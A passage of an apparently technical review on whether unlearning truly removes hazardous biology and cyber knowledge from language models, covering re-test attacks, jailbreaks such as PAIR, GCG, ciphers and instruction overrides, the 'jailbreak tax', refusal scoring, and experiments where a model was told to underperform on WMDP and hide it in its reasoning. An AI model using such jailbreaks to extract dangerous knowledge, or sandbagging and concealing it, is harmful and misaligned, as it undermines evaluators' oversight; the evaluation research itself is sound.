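A simpler problem is that the benchmark's main figure, which Diamant and colleagues present as a worst case, is the highest score over the attacks only. It leaves out the score with no attack, which was sometimes higher. SimNPO on Zephyr scored 45.6% on biology with no attack, but at most 41.4% under attack. The same happened on cybersecurity, with 34.0% without an attack and 33.5% under attack. The figure also leaves out their tests with solved examples, although ELM on Zephyr scored 55.8% with examples from ordinary biology exams, more than under any of the attacks.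 Including every score would raise SimNPO on Zephyr to 45.6% and ELM to 55.8%. The order of the methods would stay the same, but the recovered share for SimNPO would rise from 40% to 50%.

### Asking the model to reconsider

Much milder pressure brought answers back in some models. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) let unlearned models answer each hazard question and then asked them to think again. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. In one version, they only asked the model to reconsider carefully and give the best possible answer, without saying whether the first one was right. In another, they told the model its answer was wrong and did not let it choose the same letter again.

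These versions have different chance levels. Guessing gets 25% right at first, and still 25% after a plain request to reconsider. If the prompt reveals which answers are wrong, guessing again among the remaining three options raises the overall score to 50%. Scores of around 70% in the second version are therefore a smaller gain than they seem next to a starting score of 25%. The last column of the table avoids this problem by counting only the questions the model first got wrong, where guessing gives 33%.

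| Biology questions | First answer | After a plain request to reconsider | Missed questions answered correctly after being told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| Llama, NPO with training on ordinary text | 25.4% | 52.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8% | 55.3% | 51.4% |
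| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 24.9% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| Zephyr, NPO with training on ordinary text | 25.5% | 36.6% | 50.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1% | 29.2% | 34.9% |

The rise from 25.4% to 52.8% is strong evidence of suppressed knowledge, because the request contained no information about the question and the original model did not improve when it got the same request. Measured against the original's score after reconsidering, the recovered share is 69%. Random changes would have brought no gain, but the model changed its answer on 32.6% of the questions and gained 27.4 points, so at least five in six of its changes went from a wrong answer to the right one.

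The unlearned Llama models even did better than the original on the questions each model had first missed. This makes sense if the original mostly misses questions it can't answer, while the unlearned models also miss some they could answer.

But these models had also lost much of their general ability. The same kind of NPO model scored only 30.0% on MMLU, compared with 57.4% for the original. So the unlearning had made it fail multiple-choice questions in general, and the request to reconsider partly undid that. The result shows that the biology knowledge survived in this model, but it is weaker evidence about an NPO model trained more carefully to keep its general ability.

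The results for RMU were different. Asking the model to reconsider did not improve its accuracy, and its answers after being told it was wrong were barely better than guesses. When the RMU version of Llama was told its answer was wrong and could choose any letter, it changed its answer only 17.6% of the time. Pan and Wang call this rigidity, not proof of erasure. Stronger unlearning with the other methods also reduced the recovery, but those models stopped responding to corrections too.

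The Llama model with RMU came from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), in which people tried to jailbreak it by hand over several turns. Pan and Wang cite that work as evidence that unlearning is vulnerable to such attacks. RMU's stable score in Pan and Wang's own test doesn't contradict this, because their test used a fixed follow-up, while a person can adapt to each reply.

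Pan and Wang also asked the model five other questions before the hazard question, and told it whether each answer was right. This recovered much less, raising the NPO models' scores by ten points at most. On Llama, sociology questions helped about as much as hazard questions, so the conversation probably helped mainly by getting the models to answer multiple-choice questions properly again.

The MMLU score of the Llama version of RMU fell from 55.2% to 23.0% when each question followed a conversation about hazardous biology, but rose to about 61% when the conversation was about sociology. This matches Łucki and colleagues' observation that one hazardous word disrupts everything after it. An attack that approaches the subject through related questions can therefore trigger this disruption, which may be one reason why Crescendo failed on RMU.

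### Role-play and stories

In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote the cybersecurity questions in four ways that resemble everyday jailbreaks. They presented each question as a hypothetical case, asked the model to play a professor, told it to ignore its earlier instructions, or put the question in a short story. They tested Gemma-2-2b, a small chat model that scored 37.6% on the standard questions before unlearning.

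One of the methods they tested leaves the weights unchanged and uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, to turn down a feature related to cyber threats while the model runs. This lowered the standard score to 29.9%, but the model scored between 33% and 42% on the four rewritten sets. The unchanged weights already show, without a re-test, that the model still contains the knowledge. The scores on the rewritten sets suggest that turning down one feature is not enough to stop the model from using that knowledge in its answers.

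The size of that effect is uncertain. Wang and colleagues did not report the original model's scores on the rewritten questions, and 42% is higher than the original scored on the standard ones. Their printed examples also contain no answer options, so it is unclear what score guessing would give. If the rewritten questions were easier for every model, some of the rise did not come from getting around the unlearning. The steered model was also impaired, scoring 0% on a school mathematics test on which the original scored 43.8%.

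Their own method, SSPU, changes the model's weights to push activations on hazardous text towards features unrelated to the topic. It scored 23.9% on the standard questions and no more than 25% on any of the rewrites. RMU averaged about three points more than SSPU on the rewrites, which puts its average at 28% or less, close to its standard score of 27.1%. Role-play and stories therefore had no more effect on RMU than paraphrasing did in Łucki and colleagues' tests, where only changes tailored to the model's weak points brought the answers back.

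## What happens with models trained to refuse?

Models trained to refuse usually answer the WMDP questions, because the questions leave out openly dangerous material. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), every frontier model did better on the biology questions than the human experts, who scored 60.5%. Yet OpenAI's o4-mini refused every question in a set that was openly harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports normal accuracy of 84.8% on a sample of 400 WMDP questions. Refusals start to distort scores when the questions look more dangerous or the developer has made the model more cautious, and testers then have to decide how to count the refusals.

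### One model, three scores

Suppose a model gets 1,000 four-option questions. It refuses 400, answers 600 and gets 420 of those right. On the 400 it refuses, the letter it assigns the highest probability is correct 240 times.

| How the tester treats a refusal | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a wrong answer | 420 / 1,000 | 42% |
| Drops the question | 420 / 600 | 70% |
| Uses letter scoring, which ignores it | (420 + 240) / 1,000 | 66% |

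Counting refusals as wrong answers measures what a user would get. Leaving refusals out gives too high a score here, because the refused questions are harder for the model (60% right, compared with 70% for the others).

Letter scoring looks like the best of the three, but it needs the model's probabilities, which a tester who sees only the replies doesn't have. It also fails if refusal training has changed which letters the model favours, as in Łucki and colleagues' model, whose score rose from 27.9% to about 50% with an optimised prefix.

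### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse, but make its answers less accurate. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Answers to openly dangerous requests are hard to grade, so they took questions with known answers and made Llama 3.1 models refuse them. For 1,000 WMDP biology questions, they either instructed the model not to discuss biology or fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which the reply was a refusal. They also had each model's accuracy from before it was made to refuse, as a baseline.

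They then tried eight jailbreaks. One was an extra instruction cancelling the ban, and another was further training on ordinary questions and answers, which isn't a re-test. A third put up to 200 examples of a compliant model before the question. Two used automated searches, one of them GCG. One translated the question into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. In the last two, PAIR and TAP, a second model, told not to change the question itself, kept rewriting the prompt until the target answered.

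Nikolić and colleagues kept two things apart:

*success rate* = questions answered / questions asked

*accuracy given success* = questions answered correctly / questions answered

The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbroken model has lost:

*tax* = (original accuracy − accuracy given success) / original accuracy.

Suppose a jailbreak gets the 70B model to answer 900 of the 1,000 questions, and the model gets 540 right. The success rate is 90% and the accuracy given success is 60%. The original accuracy was 79.2%, so the tax is (79.2 − 60) / 79.2, or 24%. The table repeats the calculation for the other two sizes and adds the tax for a model that only guesses.

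| Llama 3.1 model | Original accuracy | Tax if 60% of the answers are right | Tax if the model guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 69.5% | 14% | 64% |
| 70B | 79.2% | 24% | 68% |
| 405B | 82.8% | 28% | 70% |

So the tax on these questions can hardly exceed 70%, even for a jailbreak that erases everything the model knows. The tax also makes the loss look smaller than the recovered share does. The 70B model in the example has a tax of 24%, but its recovered share is (60 − 25) / (79.2 − 25), or 65%, so it has lost 35% of its advantage over guessing.

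On the WMDP questions, the instruction cancelling the ban worked on the 70B model without any loss of accuracy. The ban had therefore left the knowledge intact, so any loss under the other attacks came from the jailbreak. Further training and the long list of examples also largely preserved accuracy. PAIR succeeded about as often as further training but reduced accuracy far more. On the 405B model, the jailbreaks that succeeded most often, such as PAIR, tended to reduce accuracy the most.

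With the list of examples, the 70B model answered fewer than 20% of the WMDP questions. The low jailbreak tax for this method was therefore measured on a small group of questions, which may have been easier than the rest. Translation has the same problem as in the tests of unlearned models. The formula compares the model's accuracy in Swahili with the original model's accuracy in English, so it counts errors caused by poor Swahili as part of the jailbreak tax.

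The study's largest losses were on mathematics, where the tax reached 92%. Losses can be this large because the model has to write a number, so guessing earns almost nothing. PAIR removed 91% of the accuracy on school word problems and more than 80% on the hardest competition problems, where TAP and translation each removed more than 40%. One mistake in a chain of reasoning makes the answer wrong, whereas many biology questions need only one fact, so these figures are weak evidence about hazard questions.

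One of the mathematics tests used a model's own refusal training instead of a ban the researchers had added. They rewrote word problems to mention things like bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. The jailbreaks PAIR and TAP got answers in over 99% of cases, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. The researchers measured this loss against versions about unicorns and magic potions, so strange wording alone doesn't explain it.

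A low score after a successful jailbreak can understate what a model knows. If a jailbroken model answers every question and gets 45% right, it may know 45% of the material, or it may know 80% and answer less accurately because of the jailbreak prompt. Testing a version that never refused, with and without the same jailbreak, would help distinguish these cases, since any drop in its score must come from the prompt.

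### A smaller tax on stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Anthropic researchers, found much smaller losses on stronger models. The researchers ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and five multiple-choice tests. Most of the jailbreaks came from people attacking real safeguards, and 19 of the 28 disguised the text with a cipher. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length. Across all models, it was 12.0% on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that needs more reasoning.

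In an earlier study, Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did not have a lower jailbreak tax, but the two studies measure different things. Zhu and colleagues divide correct answers by all the questions in the test, so a model loses accuracy when it can't decode a cipher and gives no usable answer. Nikolić and colleagues would count that response as a failed jailbreak and leave it out of the tax calculation. Haiku 4.5 failed to decode several ciphers that Opus 4.5 could read, which accounts for part of the difference between small and large models. The earlier study also used no cipher jailbreaks.

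I would not carry the 12.0% over to other models without checking.

Zhu and colleagues tested only one model family, took the best of ten ways of phrasing each question, and used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. But their results suggest that a low score after a jailbreak is better evidence of missing knowledge in a strong model than in a weak one. Most unlearning experiments use small models, whose scores are likely to drop more as a side effect of the jailbreak itself.

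How much accuracy a model loses also depends on the jailbreak. One attack adds a prefix, found by automated search, that defeats the separate filter that monitors the conversation but leaves the question unchanged. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under this attack. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

### Answering is not the same as knowing

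Many safety tests record only whether a model complies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested refusals on 500 harmful prompts in 44 languages, using a main translation and two paraphrases of each prompt in every language. All seven models gave unsafe answers more often to the paraphrases than to the main translation, by up to 3.7 percentage points. This did not happen with a second set of 200 prompts in 60 languages. The researchers think this is because the second set consists of short, direct requests, which a paraphrase mostly repeats, while the first set puts requests in a misleading framing that a paraphrase can change.

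In the second set, translating the prompts from English raised Olmo-3.1-32B's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 13.7% but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 13.0% to 5.3%. Results also depended on the particular items a prompt mentioned. When the researchers swapped only those items and kept the rest of the wording, testing a single version missed about half of the prompts for which at least one version would have got past the model's refusals.

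These figures show how often models fail to refuse. A second model judged whether each reply was unsafe compliance, but nobody checked the replies against a list of correct answers. A model that no longer refuses in Swahili may be giving correct information or making things up.

The same distinction affects comparisons between public models. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of biology prompts that models should either refuse or answer, found that compliance with the dangerous prompts varied by more than 90 points across 52 frontier models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses these prompts, counts any reply that addresses the request as compliance, even if it is incomplete or wrong. A model that confidently gives wrong answers therefore looks less safe than one that knows the answers and declines. On a knowledge test with equally dangerous questions, where refusals count as wrong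 answers, the ranking could reverse.

### How developers deal with refusals

Companies can avoid much of this by testing a *helpful-only* model, a version not trained to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes some of its biological tests as prone to "refusal-based underperformance". Several published scores on those tests come from an earlier helpful-only version. OpenAI has also invited outside experts to question a helpful-only model.

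OpenAI used a different rule for refusals on four tests of GPT-6 Astra's practical laboratory knowledge, publishing both the ordinary score and one that counts every refusal as a success. The difference between the two scores is the refusal rate, which is used to calculate the middle column below. The last column gives OpenAI's threshold for treating a result as a warning sign, which is based on how experts did.

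| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals dropped | Refusals right | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published protocols, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols, open-ended | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The rule changes the verdict only for tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing the work. That test has 60 four-option questions, and the scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals or partial replies. The model is above the warning level if those 16 are counted as right or dropped. If each gets 25% credit, as a guess would, the model scores 42 out of 60, or 70%, which is below the warning level.

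Counting refusals as correct answers gives what OpenAI calls a conservative upper bound. This cautious approach is sensible for a company deciding whether to add safeguards, but it is a poor way to measure progress because a model that refuses more will score higher without knowing more. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to safety training.

Outside evaluators have scored refusals differently. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra on the same virology questions and left refused questions out of the score, which was 57.8%. SecureBio reported that an earlier OpenAI model scored 52.0% and refused no questions, so the way refusals were scored didn't affect that result.

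A helpful-only model can be tested without a jailbreak, which avoids the jailbreak tax, but it isn't exactly the released model without refusals. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it had not directly compared the helpful-only version with the final model but expected them to be similar in the capabilities that matter for risk. Both of its system cards mention that the helpful-only model still sometimes refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks. OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored lower than the standard one on a protein prediction test (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly higher on a test of how viruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42). These differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that refusals were hiding much ability on those tests.

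Removing refusal training also doesn't stop a model from giving wrong answers on purpose. When OpenAI instructed its models to underperform on the WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to hide the underperformance, its written reasoning revealed it less than 11% of the time. The experiment shows that Astra can hide knowledge when instructed to, but not that it does so unprompted.

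### What outsiders can learn from the public model

Researchers outside the companies often have only the public version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this version's safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that limits on the number of queries can leave too few results for reliable statistics. They point out that a company can let evaluators query a helpful-only model, with its filters off, without showing them the model's internals. Letter scoring requires somewhat more access, because the evaluators must see the probabilities of the answer letters. Seeing the model's written reasoning can also help them tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

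Without such access, an outsider can still report a range, counting refusals as wrong at one end and right at the other. For Astra's tacit knowledge test, that range would be 63% to 90%, which is too wide to be very informative. A jailbreak may narrow it if the tester also measures how much the jailbreak lowers accuracy on harmless questions of similar difficulty. If accuracy on those falls from 80% to 60%, a score of 50% on the hazard questions probably understates the model's knowledge. Any correction for this can only be rough, because the jailbreak may affect the two sets of questions differently.

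Models with downloadable weights are easier to check because anyone can train the refusals away. In Nikolić and colleagues' experiments, this training mostly preserved accuracy.

Someone testing a commercial service may not know which model gave an answer. According to Anthropic, when Claude Fable 5's biology filters trigger, a Claude Opus model replies instead. An outside tester who sends Fable 5 hazard questions without recording which model replied would be averaging the scores of two different models.

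## When a score rises, did the test find knowledge or put it there?

A jailbreak can make a model seem to know less than it does. Re-tests can also make a model seem to know more than it does, because the prompt may contain the answers, or because a tester who tries enough prompts will get a high score from one of them by luck. Łucki and colleagues used an optimised prefix to raise an unlearned model's score on hazardous biology to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues suspect *information injection*, meaning that the prefix itself supplied the knowledge the test was meant to detect.

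### Room for 1,430 bits

Feng and colleagues compare two amounts of information. Saying which of four options is right takes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. For about 1,300 questions and an accuracy of about 55%, the right answers come to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

The prefix has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can carry up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The prefix is therefore long enough to contain every answer the model got right. Feng and colleagues conclude that it may have introduced new knowledge instead of restoring old knowledge. Their calculation overstates how much the prefix would need to hold. If it contained the answers to 39% of the questions, guessing on the rest would bring the score to 53.9%, and storing those answers takes only about 980 bits.

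But 1,500 bits is an upper limit. A hundred random tokens have the same capacity and contain no biology. A prefix can contain the answers only if the search that produced it had access to them, and this search mostly didn't. Łucki and colleagues ran it on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and then scored the prefix on all 1,273. If they picked the best of their 24 prefixes by score, that choice added at most log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. The search also used the original model, which has the knowledge, but only to compare how the two models process prompts built on those six questions.

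The unlearned model would also have to decode the prefix by working out which part of a meaningless string belongs to which question. Feng and colleagues point out that language models can in principle approximate any function from one sequence to another. But that result is about what a network can do with the right weights, and a prefix doesn't change the weights.

### A prefix from a model that had seen the test

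To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on the WMDP biology test itself until it overfitted to the questions. They then used seven of those questions to search for a prefix that worked on this model. When they gave the prefix to the ordinary version of the model, which had not been trained on the test, its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

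The experiment shows that an optimised prefix can raise a model's score by 14 points even when the model has not undergone unlearning. A rise of that size in an unlearned model is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the unlearning had hidden knowledge.

The higher score doesn't show where the extra 177 or so right answers came from. Feng and colleagues take them as a sign that the prefix injected knowledge of the test. But the search for the prefix used only a handful of questions, so it is hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to the rest. The prefix may instead have helped a weak model use what it already knew or handle the format better. The model's ordinary score of 39.9% is lower than the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got by always choosing the longest option, so it could have improved a good deal without learning any biology.

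The researchers could settle this by overfitting the first model to deliberately wrong answers and searching for a prefix in the same way. If the ordinary model then gave those wrong answers, the prefix must have supplied them. A simpler check would be to run the search on the ordinary model and see whether the gain is just as large.

The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues attacked scored 64.7% without a prefix after a correction to its activations, which shows that it had kept much of the knowledge. The only open question is how much of its 53.9% score with the prefix came from the prefix itself.

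Feng and colleagues recommend that testers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may carry. Counting tokens would be a poor way to set it, because several paragraphs of Hindi filler are far longer than 100 tokens but contain no biology, while a four-word hint can give an answer away. It would be more useful to report how many of the test's answers were available to the person or program that wrote the prompt. That number is six for the disputed prefix and all of them for REBEL, the attack that reached 93% on 100 questions.

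### Answers that follow a pattern

A prefix can supply the answers without listing each one if they follow a pattern. The short instruction "Choose the longest option" is worth 21 points on the biology test. Testing a prefix on questions the search never used doesn't rule out this kind of help, because the pattern holds for those questions too.

Researchers had a similar dispute several years earlier over tests of what language models know. In these tests, a model fills a gap in a sentence, such as "Dante was born in ___". Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, studied automated searches that improve the wording of such prompts for BERT, an early language model. The searches used up to 1,000 facts for each type of relation, such as place of birth. None of those facts appeared in the test, so they should not have given away the answers, since knowing where Dante was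 born should not help anyone work out where John Donne was born.

The facts used in the search made many of the test facts predictable. A simple statistical classifier that had seen only those facts got 24.6% of the test right. It had learned, for instance, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Zhong and colleagues then separated the test facts that such methods could predict from the ones they couldn't.

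| Prompts for BERT | All facts | Predictable facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Words found by search (AutoPrompt) | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Numerical inputs found by search (OptiPrompt) | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over the handwritten prompts on the predictable facts and only two on the other facts, so most of its improvement probably came from patterns. One of its prompts, for positions people had held, made BERT answer "bishop" every time. OptiPrompt gained nearly nine points on the other facts, which suggests that it also recovered some real knowledge. Zhong and colleagues caution, however, that those facts might be predictable in ways they didn't test. Two years later *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of these tests, still called it unclear whether optimised prompts add new knowledge to a model.

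A search has far less chance to learn patterns from six questions than from 1,000, so the problem is less serious for Łucki and colleagues' prefix than for AutoPrompt. But the longest-option rule is simple enough that a search might learn it from six questions.

### Hints in the prompt

Some leaks are much more obvious. Diamant and colleagues planned to include PAIR in their WMDP++ benchmark. In this attack, one model repeatedly rewrites the prompt for another. The attacking model began stating the answer in its introduction to the question. Diamant and colleagues stopped this by checking whether the target was merely repeating a fact from the prompt. The attacker then gave indirect hints, which they found no reliable way to block, so they dropped PAIR.

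The earlier question about which organelle produces most of a cell's ATP can illustrate both leaks. A direct leak would be to open with "Mitochondria supply most of an animal cell's energy." An indirect leak would be to open with "I have been reading about how cells use oxygen to break down sugar," which names no organelle but points a model with some basic knowledge of biology towards the right option. Leaks can arise without anyone intending them, because a rewriting loop that rewards correct answers will tend to keep whatever wording produces those answers, including hints.

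Even weak hints raise the score a lot. If each prompt rules out one wrong option and the model knows nothing else, it will score 33%, which is a recovered share of 21% if the original model scored 65%. With two wrong options ruled out, the score is 50% and the recovered share is 63%.

Solved examples might also leak knowledge by teaching the subject. We can check this with Diamant and colleagues' results, because the team used examples with three levels of similarity to the hazard questions and also gave them to the original models.

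| Biology accuracy | No examples | Other hazard questions | Safe questions on nearby topics | School and college biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 69.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 29.6% | 34.3% | 39.1% |
| Zephyr, original | 65.9% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 39.7% | 47.1% | 55.8% |

Using other hazard questions as examples helped ELM least, and on Llama it lowered the score. These questions should have helped most if the examples taught hazardous biology. The original models gained two points at most. ELM's rise to 55.8% on Zephyr is therefore very unlikely to come from facts in the examples, since school biology includes little of what the test covers.

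Larger numbers of examples may raise a score by teaching the model patterns in the questions. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors, and its accuracy on other questions from the same set improved significantly. Phi-1.5 came out before those authors were invented, so it can't have been recalling them. This was fine-tuning rather than a re-test, but a prompt with hundreds of solved questions could teach the same kind of pattern.

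### How much luck can add

A benchmark score is an estimate with a margin of error, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how researchers should calculate and report it. For a model that guesses on *n* four-option questions, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*).

The standard error is 1.2 percentage points with the 1,273 biology questions, so about 95% of scores from random guessing will fall between 22.6% and 27.4%. With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points.

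Those ranges apply to a single prompt chosen in advance. A tester who tries many prompts and reports only the best score is selecting for good luck. The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or 2.3 points on the biology test. The next table gives the expected best score for a model that only guesses.

| Prompts tried | Best score on 1,273 questions | Best score on 100 questions |
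|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25% |
| 10 | 26.9% | 32% |
| 20 | 27.3% | 33% |
| 42 | 27.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 28.0% | 36% |

A model often gives the same wrong answer to several versions of a question, so real prompts are not independent and the expected gain is smaller than in the table. Luck could still account for some of the small rises described earlier. In Jang and colleagues' study, the best of ten changes raised RepNoise's score by 1.5 points and GradDiff's by 1.4, less than the 1.9 points expected from picking the best of ten independent scores. Luck can't explain a score of 53.9%, whether it is the best of 24 or of 1,000.

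The effect is much larger if the tester picks the best prompt separately for each question. A model that guesses independently on 20 versions of a question will get at least one right 99.7% of the time. A tester who counts a question as recovered after a single success will therefore conclude that the model knows the answer to nearly every question.

Picking a single prompt for the whole test is easier to correct for. The tester can divide the questions in half at random, choose the best prompt on one half and report its score on the other. If all the prompts are equally useless, the chosen prompt did best on the first half by luck, and its expected score on the second is 25%. Scoring only half the questions raises the standard error from 1.2 points to 1.7, but the tester can recover most of the lost precision by repeating the procedure with the halves swapped and averaging the two scores.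 Questions written from the same paper should go into the same half, since a prompt that happens to suit one will probably suit the others.

Comparing answers question by question also helps show whether a gain could be chance, because the same net gain is weaker evidence when more answers changed in both directions. Suppose a new wording of a 1,273-question test turns 60 wrong answers into right ones and 40 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is 20 questions, or 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly √(60 + 40) / 1,273, or 0.8 points. If the same gain came from 160 improvements and 140 losses, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and the gain could easily be chance.

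### Running the prompt where there is nothing to find

Splitting the questions removes luck but not hints or patterns. To detect those, a tester can give the same prompt to a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have released models trained on text with hazardous biology filtered out, and an unfiltered one for comparison. If a prompt raises the filtered model's score as much as the unlearned model's, the rise is not evidence of suppressed knowledge.

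The filtered model also gives a better baseline than 25%, since test-taking skill alone can earn more than that. The recovered share then becomes

(unlearned model − filtered model) / (original model − filtered model),

with the same prompt in front of all three. This is the same correction that Skow and colleagues made for invented authors. Suppose the scores with the prompt are 50% for the unlearned model, 40% for the filtered one and 66% for the original. The recovered share is 10 / 26, or 38%, whereas subtracting 25% instead of 40% would give 61%. The models should be otherwise alike, which is a practical obstacle, because nobody has a filtered version of Zephyr.

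An optimised prefix needs a stricter version of this control. A prefix fitted to one model may have no effect on another, so the tester should repeat the whole search on the model without the knowledge. Zhong and colleagues did this with a copy of BERT whose weights were random, and OptiPrompt still got some "facts" out of it. AutoPrompt got none, but a search can fail on a random network simply because the network is hard to steer. The failure therefore doesn't show that AutoPrompt's scores on the real BERT came only from the model's knowledge. For six types of relation, it had found prompts that made the real BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time.

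Researchers can build as many such models as they need when the facts are invented. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on facts about invented authors and 30 on similar material without those facts, then checked how well 12 measures distinguished the two groups. The results below are the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than one without them, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

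| What the measure uses | Ordinary question | Reworded question | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the right answer's wording | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.82 | 0.71 | not tested |

With the jailbreak, a model that had never seen the facts would outscore one that had in about one pair in six. A model can score well on overlap without knowing the fact by reproducing unrelated parts of the expected sentence. Rewording improved one measure and made the other worse, so changing a question doesn't always make it better at detecting knowledge. However, none of these 60 models had gone through unlearning, and suppressed knowledge may be harder to detect. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) used the same design to compare 20 measures. Its own measure, which uses a model's activations, was the best at separating models that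 had seen the facts from those that hadn't.

The original model is an easier control, because every unlearning study already has one. If a prompt also raises the original model's score, it is probably helping with the test in general, as Feng and colleagues' prefix may have done. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in a study where one team built models that deliberately underperform and another tried to identify them. Unusually large gains after further training were a fairly useful sign of hidden ability, but they risked false alarms. To interpret a rise, a tester needs to know how much an honest model would gain from the same treatment.

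A third control removes the question, so the model sees only the added text and the four options. The tester compares the model's score with its score from the options alone, because large models can score over 50% on the biology test without seeing the question or the added text. If the added text raises the score even without a question, it must contain a hint or help the model exploit the options. The tester can distinguish between these by shuffling the added texts so that each one precedes the wrong question. A hint about mitochondria wouldn't help with a question about bones, but general help with multiple-choice tests would still work.

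Jang and colleagues' Hindi filler seems to have uncovered knowledge that was already in the model, although they didn't design it as a control experiment. On Llama, it raised ELM's score by 22 points, while none of the other seven unlearned models gained more than four. If the filler had supplied answers or a general trick for the test, at least PB&J and RR should have improved as well, because they had kept most of their general ability.

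## If no prompt brings the answers back, is the knowledge gone?

After RMU, Llama-3-8B stayed close to chance under all of Diamant and colleagues' attacks. This doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the model may need a prompt that nobody tried, or it may be too damaged to use what it still holds. Trying more prompts can't rule out these possibilities. As Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Researchers therefore also check by changing the model itself.

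### Training on something else

The simplest check is to fine-tune the model on a little text almost unrelated to the hazardous topic, as Doshi and Stickland did with ordinary web pages. This text contains almost none of the answers, so if the model quickly starts answering correctly again, the knowledge must already have been in its weights.

The closer the training text comes to the topic, the more it may teach the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to train on the forgotten topic without that problem. They began by defining complete removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949 (the answer is 1948). If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should look just as they would have if the right answer had been 1949. In symbols,

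*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the answer, θ stands for the original weights, *U*(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and *I* for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by trying to get the facts out.

They made Llama-3-8B forget 785 facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. They chose facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and also used a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. Their measure was

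*recovery rate* = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for each of RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers, as long as the unlearning had not greatly reduced the model's general ability. This rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 65%, a model that only guesses would have a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, and the recovered share would be about 80% after correcting for guessing, so most of the knowledge had still survived.

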